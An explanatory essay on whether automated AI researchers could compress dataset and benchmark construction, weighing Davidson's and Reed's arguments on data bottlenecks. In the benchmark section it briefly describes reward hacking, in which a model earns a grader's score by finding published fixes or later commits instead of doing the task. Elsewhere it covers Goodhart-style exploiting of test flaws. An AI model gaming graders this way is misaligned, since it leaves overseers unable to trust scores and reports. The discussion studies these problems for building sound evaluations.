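# Whether automated AI researchers could compress dataset and benchmark construction

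## What building a dataset or benchmark involves

Modern AI systems learn from datasets, and their developers measure them with benchmarks. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as web pages, solved mathematics problems or recorded speech. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems. People have often needed months or years to build either. The term "data construction" covers specifying a dataset or benchmark, collecting or generating its contents, labelling them, checking them and testing the result.

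An automated AI researcher would be an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher or engineer with little or no human help. If many such systems existed, their research might speed up AI progress, in a period called takeoff. If the speed-up comes from better algorithms and data on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists generating training data among the jobs that AI systems already help with. A companion simulation by Forethought counts both data and algorithms as "software", and models software progress using two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments. That simplification is reasonable for algorithms but less obviously right for data, because some datasets also depend on volunteers, instruments or the passage of time.

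Developers use data in pretraining, in reinforcement learning and in evaluation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a body of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Pretraining needs a large and varied body of text, often trillions of tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The data are training environments, which consist of tasks, the tools and setting in which the model works, and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give an example in which the model has to build a pivot table in a cloned spreadsheet program. The grader compares the output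 with a reference solution.

Evaluation also uses tasks, but to measure a model rather than train it, so a benchmark needs tasks the model was not trained on. It also needs trusted labels, meaning answers supported by a competent person, a proof, a measurement or an outcome. It often needs a human baseline, which records how well people do on the same tasks and how long they take.

### The stages, and what each one waits on

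Building a dataset or benchmark takes roughly six stages. Builders specify what they want, source or generate the material, label it, check it, test it by training or evaluating models on it, and revise it. The speed of a stage can depend on thinking, computation, people or events.

Thinking is any cognitive work, such as choosing topics, writing prompts, coding a grader or reading output for mistakes. Computation is time on chips. A stage waits on people when a person has to act and a machine can't substitute, as when a patient consents, a publisher grants a licence or a volunteer sits a test. A stage waits on events when it needs observed data, which are records of something that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has measured yet, such as next month's election result or the yield of a field trial.

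A project's budget does not show whether it needs people for their thinking or because the work requires a human. A good enough model could take over from a contractor who writes programming tasks, because the project is waiting on the contractor's thinking. It could not replace a volunteer whose completion time goes into a human baseline, because the builders want to know how long a person takes.

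A hypothetical team wants a trillion tokens of web text rewritten as textbook passages and as questions with answers. Having a model rewrite existing documents in other forms to make more training text is called rephrasing. The result is synthetic data, which is training data that a model produces rather than data recorded from people or the world.

Specifying the dataset takes only thought. The team decides which pages to draw on, which forms of text to ask for and which weaknesses of the current model the new text should fix. Sourcing is quick because people have already written the raw pages, over several decades. Generating the new text takes computation. If a small model produces 5,000 tokens a second on one chip, a trillion tokens take about 56,000 chip-hours, which is more than six years on one chip or a little over two days on a thousand.

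Little needs labeling, though the team may have a second model score each passage for quality, which takes more computation. The team also checks for passages that no longer match the facts in the original, near-duplicates, and text that happens to contain benchmark questions. A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, selects which passages to keep.

Testing is slower. To learn whether the new text helps, the team trains one model on a mix that includes it and another on a mix that doesn't, then compares the two. If the rewritten passages all sound alike and the model learns less than hoped, the team changes the prompts, generates new text and trains again. These rounds have to run one after another because the team doesn't know what to change until the previous round has finished.

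A benchmark for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, goes through the same stages with different delays. One example would be a benchmark modeled on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software-repair tasks. Each task, as Barber and Denain describe it, specifies a code repository at a particular commit (a saved version) with failing tests. The environment provides the operating system and tools, and the grader runs the tests and checks whether they pass.

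Specification is harder here than for the corpus. The builders must define success, and passing the tests is only part of good engineering. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass while some make better design trade-offs. Interviewees also wanted task writers to know the subject and how people really use the tools, and to have a sense of what the best current models can and cannot do. All of this is thinking, but of a kind that people have had to learn from experience.

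The builders then source tasks from bugs that programmers have already found and fixed. If old bugs are acceptable, the material is already available. If the builders want only bugs that no current model could have seen in training, they must wait for programmers to find new ones, and the length of this stage then depends on when that happens rather than on thinking and computation.

The label is a set of tests, some of which must go from failing to passing while the rest must keep passing. If the original fix came with good tests, labeling takes almost no extra work. Otherwise, someone has to write them.

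In the checking stage, builders have to deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task. The model may search for a published solution or find the fix in later commits in the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". They were talking mainly about training environments, but a grader that models can exploit harms a benchmark in the same way.

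Next the builders run models on the tasks, which takes computation. For training tasks, several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Benchmark builders may want tasks that no model can solve, provided the tasks are possible. If a task comes from a real bug, the programmer's own repair shows that it can be solved. If someone wrote the task from scratch, another person has to solve it without seeing the answer. Measuring the human baseline also depends on how fast people can work. The builders then repair graders, drop faulty tasks and run the models again.

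### Labour hours and calendar time

A project's labour hours are the total work that goes into it. Its calendar time is how long everyone has to wait. Barber and Denain heard that a training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, which at $100 an hour would buy two to twenty hours of work. Take ten hours, then, and a benchmark of 500 tasks. That makes 5,000 labour hours. One person working a forty-hour week would need 125 weeks. Fifty people would need two and a half, if they could work without getting in each other's way. (In practice they do get in each other's way: the same interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of what they make.)

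Many copies of an AI system could share such work the same way, and might coordinate better. But some waits can't be shortened by splitting the work. If the tasks take a skilled person forty hours each, the human baseline takes at least a working week, however many volunteers take part. If the corpus goes through four rounds and each ends in a three-day training run, testing takes twelve days even if the thinking between runs takes no time. More chips can shorten a training run, but only up to a point, because each update to the model builds on the one before.

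| Stage | Rephrased corpus waits on | Agent benchmark waits on | Can many copies share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Thinking | Thinking | Only partly, since one decision constrains the next |
| Source or generate | Computation | Thinking and computation; events, if the bugs must be new | Yes, page by page or task by task, but copies cannot hurry an event |
| Label | Computation | Thinking | Yes |
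| Check | Thinking and computation | Thinking; people, for blind solutions | Yes, item by item |
| Test | Computation | Computation; people, for the human baseline | Separate runs, yes; a single training run or human attempt has a minimum length |
| Revise | Thinking, then another test | Thinking, then another test | Repairs, yes; the rounds must follow in order |

When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts increasingly limit the overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing more of the code.

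The question is how much sooner a usable dataset or benchmark would exist with AI labour that is far faster and more plentiful than today's staff. Optimists expect such labour to generate and check most of the data it needs, while sceptics reply that the most important data must come from the real world.

A corpus is usable once training on it makes a model better, and a benchmark is usable once its scores separate stronger models from weaker ones. Benchmarks also go out of date. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) reports that evaluations meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months, meaning that models score too high on them to be told apart. A benchmark that takes a year to build may already be out of date when it is released, and faster AI progress would make this more likely.

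### How far AI research was automated by November 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

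The same document gives reasons to interpret that ratio cautiously. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI divides research work into six phases, from deciding what to do to communicating results, and puts both datasets and code in the "Build" phase. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so specifying a new dataset presumably still starts with them.

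Anthropic's own index put the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" at 26% in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. The rise is very steep, but the measure is very weak, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Counts of code are more reliable but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. The company also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming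 the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. He offers this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

The nearest thing to an outside check is a METR review that came out on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main finding as Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at close to twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that the work advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

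METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, so the finding is more trustworthy than a company's own word but much less so than a replicable result. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

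A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate, and Cotra settles on a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments in turn. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

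√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays on its earlier trend, labour must then speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at around twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Still, if she is even roughly right, labour at one laboratory is already several times faster.

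According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in the conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes an Anthropic study of some 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. Scientists spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, but data collection made up only 11.5% of the Claude sessions, the largest shortfall of any activity in the study. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their working time and made up 33.7% of sessions. Most of these scientists do not build datasets for AI, and the share of sessions does not measure hours saved.

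## The case that AI labour can build the data it needs

METR's tentative view that data would not hold Anthropic back covered only the following twelve months. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a much bolder claim in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He thinks data shortages will slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and that AI systems will then quickly learn most of the work in the economy.

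### Kinds of shortage and phases of progress

Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data demonstrates the right skills at too low a level, and adding expert solutions to hard mathematics problems, for example, might help. A shortage of coverage means the data lacks a skill altogether. For example, a developer may have plenty of finished financial models but no record of how an analyst builds one in Excel.

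He also divides future progress into three phases, though he expects them to overlap.

| Phase | Data shortages Davidson expects | Effect he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Quantity and quality of pretraining text; coverage of research skills | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality above the best human work; coverage of newly invented techniques | Slower progress that still accelerates |
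| Broad deployment | Coverage of thousands of jobs | In competitive industries, automation of most work within about a year |

His largest concession is about the first phase, which he has studied least. Code is abundant, but few records show good research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, describes a shortage of suitable experts. Training a model to resist hidden malicious instructions requires people skilled at attacking models, and few are available to hire.

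AI labour can't relieve that shortage until it can do the experts' work. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest at a later milestone, AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when its AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without recent AI. Davidson guesses that the two together might then supply ten times the labour of the humans alone. Forethought estimates in its newsletter edition that, if labour and computing power matter equally, software progress would then be about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. This is Cotra's square-root calculation in reverse. The near-doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic came with AI-assisted work, so a doubling doesn't by itself show parity.

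### Why labour might substitute for data

Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate a trend in which developers reach the same capability with less computation and less data. Davidson concludes that the explosion does not need ever more data. Developers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing the amount they train on anyway, since training the same model on ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much computation. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in many experiments.

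The evidence that AI training needs less computation than it used to is stronger than the evidence that it needs less data. An earlier Forethought report cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of that saving could come from smaller models rather than fewer examples. The report also cites a direct measurement of data efficiency, which doubled every 10 to 18 months, but this was for programs that learn Atari games. *The data black hole at the center of AI* expresses doubt that the data efficiency of training today's AI systems has improved much in recent years. Davidson also finds the record on data efficiency unclear for language models.

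This barely weakens Davidson's claim about quantity, but it makes quality more important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most past software progress may have come from better data. If so, AI researchers would have to keep improving data to sustain the trend. Davidson accepts that the explosion depends on improving data quality, so he needs a reason to think AI labour can do it.

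He reasons that an AI company can watch its models do AI research every day. Suppose a model often misreads noisy results from small experiments. Copies of the model could collect the failures, use larger experiments to find out which readings were wrong, and turn the cases into practice problems with trusted labels. They could also think for a long time to write good demonstrations, or program tests and new training environments that target the weakness. Human experts could help until fairly late in the explosion. Most of this work is limited by thinking and computation, so faster AI labour could greatly shorten it.

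The argument also assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it. An AI system can generate many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train on them. Human experts can already build environments for tasks they could not do themselves, provided they can recognise success. A model's successful attempts are then better than any demonstration the experts could give. Davidson takes this as evidence that data quality can rise above human level.

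### Learning algorithms that transfer

The need for data looks greatest in the last phase. A company that has spent the explosion training its systems on AI research will have little data about most other jobs. With today's methods, it might need millions of step-by-step records of people doing each job. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought's newsletter edition.

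Davidson expects AI researchers to have removed most of that need by then. Humans show that much better sample efficiency is possible. As Transformer points out, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Davidson sees several ways that researchers might improve the sample efficiency of AI. They might improve training from scratch, though he is unsure that this alone would match humans. They might improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its input without changing its weights. They might also get more out of each real example by generating synthetic data from it, or find a new approach.

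A method developed on digital tasks might still fail in messy real work. Davidson replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to new tasks even when a network it trained does not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer architecture for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, but people now use it for abstract mathematics.

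AI companies could also look for transfer deliberately, which evolution could not. They might develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then try it on *World of Warcraft*, specialist accounting software and awkward government IT systems. If it failed, they would revise it and try again. They could also test it on a few real-world tasks.

The distinction between network and algorithm is sound, but some of the examples are weak. Chess and Go have exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each immediately. Success at these games is poor evidence about jobs in which a good decision takes months to show results. The human example has a selection problem, because people designed modern jobs for other people to learn. The spread of the transformer is more convincing, but researchers still needed images to train the image models. A better algorithm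 reduces the amount of data each new field requires, but someone still has to obtain that data. Davidson agrees and thinks recording people at work could supply it within months.

### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson expects two slowdowns within the explosion. One begins at what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or from things experts have built. Most past improvements, such as filtering out poor text and paying for expert work, raised data quality towards this ceiling. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations.

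Nobody has data above the ceiling to sell, so AI systems must make it. One method, called iterated distillation and amplification, is to let a model think for a long time, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. This uses a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a software explosion. Data and computing power are therefore harder to separate than Davidson implies by covering computing power separately, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). However, he suggests that crossing the ceiling may not matter much if progress has not slowed in the many fields where data has been approaching it for some time.

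The other slowdown is the paradigm tax, the loss of ability when AI researchers move to techniques that no human has written about. By the time they reach parity, they will have learned today's methods from millions of posts and billions of lines of code. That material becomes less useful once they invent a successor to the transformer or a better programming language. They could then be worse than people at using the new methods, even while matching them on the old ones.

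Adding a write-up of a new technique to the next model's training data would help only a little. Current models can work with transformers because their training data includes countless tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. The original paper alone would not have been enough. AI labour could generate an equally varied collection for each new technique, but that is extra work, and Davidson concedes that models often learn less well from synthetic data than from human writing. A company could avoid these problems by keeping to familiar techniques, but having fewer ideas to choose from would also slow progress.

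One commenter on Forethought's newsletter edition raised a harder problem. Researchers have to update their research taste as the field changes, which requires learning from few examples. Acceleration may therefore be impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce that efficiency. A footnote in the same edition gives a partial answer. At parity, people would still do the parts of research for which data is scarce, and without people the AI systems would rely on constant checking and very long thinking. That may be enough to start an explosion, but those parts would take up a growing share of calendar time as the rest of the work speeds up.

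### Whether the handicap stays constant

Davidson argues that a lack of human data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose that going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one. If the lack of human data makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. The total grows from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Because both steps lack human data equally, he treats the effect as a one-time slowdown.

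In his summary, he says every new paradigm brings a similar paradigm tax, but in the body of the essay he says the tax ends once AI systems can learn well without human-written material. Acceleration would continue in either case, but might not if the tax kept growing.

Some growth is tolerable. In Davidson's example the handicap would have to be four times as large in the second step as in the first before the two took equally long. His example assumes very steep acceleration, however. Forethought's earlier report has a gentler toy model, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the efficiency of their own software on fixed chips. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before: two months, then 1.5, then 1.125. Even an endless series of them would finish within eight months. With a data handicap, doubling number *n* takes

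2 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹ × *h*ₙ months,

where *h*ₙ is the factor by which missing data lengthens that step. If *h* is always 1.5, the series takes twelve months and accelerates just as before. If *h* starts at 1 and grows by 20% with each doubling, every step takes 90% as long as the last and the series takes twenty months. If *h* grows by more than a third each time, the steps get longer and the explosion fizzles out.

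The margin also depends on how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, and its best guess for fixed hardware is about 0.5 to 2. Without a handicap, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress would therefore still accelerate if the handicap grew by up to 41% per doubling at *r* = 2, but only up to about 12% at *r* = 1.2.

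Davidson also considers a version in which data becomes gradually harder to improve on the way to the ceiling. Past trends would then already reflect this slowdown, and progress would speed up once the difficulty stopped rising. He thinks an abrupt change at the ceiling is more likely. Both versions assume that the difficulty levels off above the ceiling. This is the weakest assumption in the argument, because a checker of fixed reliability produces worse data as tasks get harder. For example, if a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 74% of the accepted answers are right when a model solves one problem in eight, but only about 24% are when it solves one in 64.

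Better models should also be better at checking data, but experiments in which models train on their own answers have had mixed results. In *VisPlay* (2025), one copy of a model wrote questions about images and another answered them. The answering model improved from 44% to 49% on the first round's questions, but the estimated accuracy of the answers used for training fell from 72% to 61% over the rounds as the questions became harder.

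In *D²Evo* (2026), a model wrote new questions based on existing "anchor" questions. Over three rounds its questions became harder, and the share of majority-vote answers that matched a reference rose from 64.5% to 76.5%. The same final-round solver answered the questions from every round, so the rise reflects better questions rather than a better solver. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's own labels became more accurate from round to round, and the model kept its accuracy on hard problems better than one trained without repeated rounds.

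Such gains may depend on careful design. *RISE* (2026) warns that a question-writing model rewarded only for difficulty may produce questions that are meaningless or impossible to answer. It uses a supervisor to screen the questions, but the supervisor is the same model that answers them, so it may have the same blind spots. *D²Evo* took its reference answers from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the one being trained. AI researchers building data better than humans can produce would have no stronger model or person to consult.

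Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns made the explosion more than twice as long, though he does not calculate this. If he is right, missing data would account for at most half the length of the slowed explosion. The delay could exceed that limit even if progress kept accelerating. In the toy model, a handicap that grows by 20% per doubling makes the explosion two and a half times as long, although each step is still faster than the last.

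## The case that the data must come from the world

A company could complete the explosion that Davidson describes and still own a system that had never closed a sale or flown a drone. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases his objection on this possibility. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. Because he would welcome the resulting delay, he invites readers to discount his argument for possible wishful thinking.

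People often confuse the claim that data construction will slow AI research itself with the claim that automated AI research, however fast, will not quickly produce skill in other fields. Reed's essay argues mainly for the second claim, and he treats coding as an exception because a company such as Anthropic is its own customer for code. If he is right only about other fields, automated AI researchers could still build datasets for programming and mathematics very quickly, while datasets about most other work would take much longer.

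### Practice, and the records it leaves

Reed notes that today's models have uneven abilities. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and they can lose at tic-tac-toe. He infers that models get good at what they have practised, and that no single general ability improves all their skills at once. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and says one engineer spends a week fixing one observed failure in a leading model. If every skill takes a week of custom work, he sees no reason why automating AI research would quickly give models skills in other fields.

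The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a similar account in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer, so developers first need experts to demonstrate the skill. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the work can be as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

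Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, treats this effort as evidence that the laboratories do not expect automated researchers to invent humanlike learning soon. If they did, they would not need to teach today's models to make a consultant's slides. That inference is weak, because companies also want revenue now. Patel himself notes in a later essay that a company can train a skill very inefficiently and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

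Davidson replies that he expects AI researchers to develop a better learning algorithm, so that a new skill would no longer need its own set of environments. Even with today's methods, a week of engineering is mostly thinking, and many AI copies could do many such weeks of work at once. They would still need to know what good work looks like in the field.

Reed doubts that AI models could learn to close funding rounds or negotiate with armed groups from existing text. Most writing about a job describes it or gives advice but leaves out the steps of doing it. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is different because the text of a program is the work itself, and programmers have published a vast amount of it. Nobody has a similar archive of people raising funds or negotiating.

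Reed's test case is Dominion, a tabletop game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes convincing advice about the game but, in Reed's experience, isn't very good at playing it. This is one person's impression of one game, and the game is a poor choice for his purpose. A missing record is a lasting obstacle only where nobody can easily make a new one, and a computer could produce a record of Dominion games by playing against itself, as with chess.

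Reed also asks how far AI coding would have got, with today's talent and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now. A million AI workers running day and night could supply ten billion hours in about fourteen months, but only if they already knew how to program, which is the skill the data was meant to teach. Transformer reports that sceptics object more generally that models don't understand messy real settings well enough to generate data about them, and won't until they have that data.

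### How much sample efficiency could help

One objection is that AI systems could learn from far less data, but Reed doubts that developers have made much progress on this. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) illustrates this doubt with two models. Developers trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise benchmark scores, while the older Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is still better at predicting spam and obscure forum posts, an ability nobody measures. On this view, Qwen3 looks stronger largely because its training covered what the tests contain.

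Patel adds that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that data must therefore drive progress, since rivals can copy data through a model's public interface but can't copy training tricks that way. His own earlier essay suggests that tricks can spread in other ways, such as rumour and hiring from competitors, so the short lag doesn't prove that data drives progress.

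He has a better argument against the hope that larger models will learn as efficiently as people. The Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with size and data, fitted prediction error with the formula

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is error that no model can remove. Suppose a developer has divided a computing budget between size and data in the best way. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term, and the developer can then cut the data until the last term has grown to fill the gap. The data requirement falls by a factor of

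(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten and puts the human advantage between thousands and millions. Closing that gap would take a new learning algorithm of the kind Davidson expects.

Reed's deeper objection is that efficiency gains do not help when the relevant data does not exist. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine. He accepts that AI could speed up drone design, but doubts that a future Claude could produce a better drone without advice from the front line or the chance to watch prototypes crash.

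The argument holds for a field with no data, but few fields have none. A designer can learn a good deal about a new drone from physics and the records of older aircraft. If a learner needs 10,000 hours of practice and has ten, a thousandfold gain in efficiency is enough. Davidson accepts that AI systems will need some real data for each job and disputes only the amount. Much of the drone example holds despite this reply, because someone must still build and fly the prototypes, one round after another.

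### Learning on the job

A developer might also release a system without these skills and have it learn them at work. This would require continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. Current systems mostly pass written notes from one session to the next. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares this to a line of saxophone students who have never played and who each read the previous student's notes. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

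Reed doubts that isolated researchers could perfect continual learning, because they would lack the varied set of real problems that evolution had for comparing methods. He quotes Herbie Bradley's warning against treating AI laboratories "as a black box separate from the world". Davidson's plan to test each method on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few real jobs would supply at least part of that set of problems.

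Patel's account of evolution gives Davidson some support. The human genome is about three gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored a trained network in the genome. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If so, a very efficient learner has a compact design that researchers might find. But evolution tested candidate designs over whole lifetimes in the real world, which is Reed's point.

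In December 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve this problem. By June 2026 he was leaving the question for a future essay. He expected continual learning to reach human level only after another five to ten years of gradual progress. He also expected diminishing returns from experience, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a great deal from their work and the next thousand learning less. An earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site describes the result as a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems learn while doing different jobs across the economy.

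### Knowledge that only a market reveals

AI companies might try to simulate the missing experience. Reed answers with an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, although he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. Hayek argued that a central planner can't gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people who reveal it through what they buy, sell and refuse. Reed concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate some kinds of practice data, because customers' choices don't exist until somebody offers them the product.

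A developer could build simulated diners from old reviews, and an AI manager for a new restaurant could learn to please them. The manager would then know what past diners said they liked, but not whether people in one neighbourhood will pay for a new menu. Somebody has to open the restaurant to collect that data. Reed makes a similar point with Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning, but once he faces the other players, his plans stop predicting anything within minutes.

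Reed calls this the more speculative part of his case and isn't sure he fully understands Hayek. The argument shows that some results can't be known in advance, but it is less clear that an AI system needs them before it can be competent. Hayek's planner had to direct a whole economy, while a new restaurant manager runs one business, and people do that with imperfect knowledge and some early mistakes. Davidson expects AI systems to build realistic practice tasks from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI, and to learn the rest from modest amounts of real experience.

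In a footnote, Reed credits Bradley with the further worry that the tasks in an economy may change as AI systems take over some of them. Data recorded before the change would then be a poor guide to the work that remains, and developers would have to keep collecting new data.

They would also need permission. Reed thinks the holders of such data have much more power than they realise. Davidson considers whether firms would refuse to share a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to record the work, since a firm's private data often keeps it ahead of competitors. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests AI companies could pay more for the data than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps in their own shares. They could also train a private model for each firm, although learning would be slower than if firms pooled their data. He concedes that distrust, employee resistance and law could block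 either deal, but expects competition to gradually overcome firms' resistance.

Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who share their sessions and to withhold the best models from those who refuse. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, projects that laboratories will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Money may not be the only limit, though, because paying for data about a slow event does not make the event happen sooner.

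### Goodhart's law in a closed laboratory

The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects isolated AI researchers to improve their models against benchmarks until the models look superintelligent, but he expects much of the gain not to carry over outside the laboratory. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In a field such as politics, a laboratory would find it even harder to tell whether its test measured the right thing.

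The harm this does depends on the kind of error in the test. Suppose AI researchers try 1,000 learning methods whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the test adds random error with the same standard deviation, the top-scoring method will look about 4.6 units better than average but will really be about 2.3 units better. If the error is three times as large, the top-scoring method will look about ten units better but will really be about one unit better. Random error therefore wastes much of the search, but the researchers still make progress.

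Reed's scenario is worse, because some methods will score well by exploiting a persistent flaw in the test. Searching harder then finds better exploits, and true quality may stop rising. AI labour can write new tests very quickly, but they may share the old flaw if it's unclear what success looks like. Davidson's few real-world tasks would help here, especially if researchers used them sparingly, since optimising against them every day would make them another target.

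### Whether AI research itself needs outside data

In an interview with Transformer, Reed made the stronger claim that data will also slow AI research. This research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of work and running huge computer clusters. He said that much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. He thinks even an ambitious effort to record experts would need months of data and fail on the first attempt, and developers would have to learn how to use the new material. He expects such obstacles to lengthen a takeoff by several years. He also thinks automated researchers would be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

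Some of his examples fit this claim better than others. He lists chip production among the skills to be learned, but a software intelligence explosion does not require it. Research taste is a better example, and Davidson concedes it. But once AI systems do the research, their work happens inside the company, so a laboratory is less cut off from reality in AI research than in any other field.

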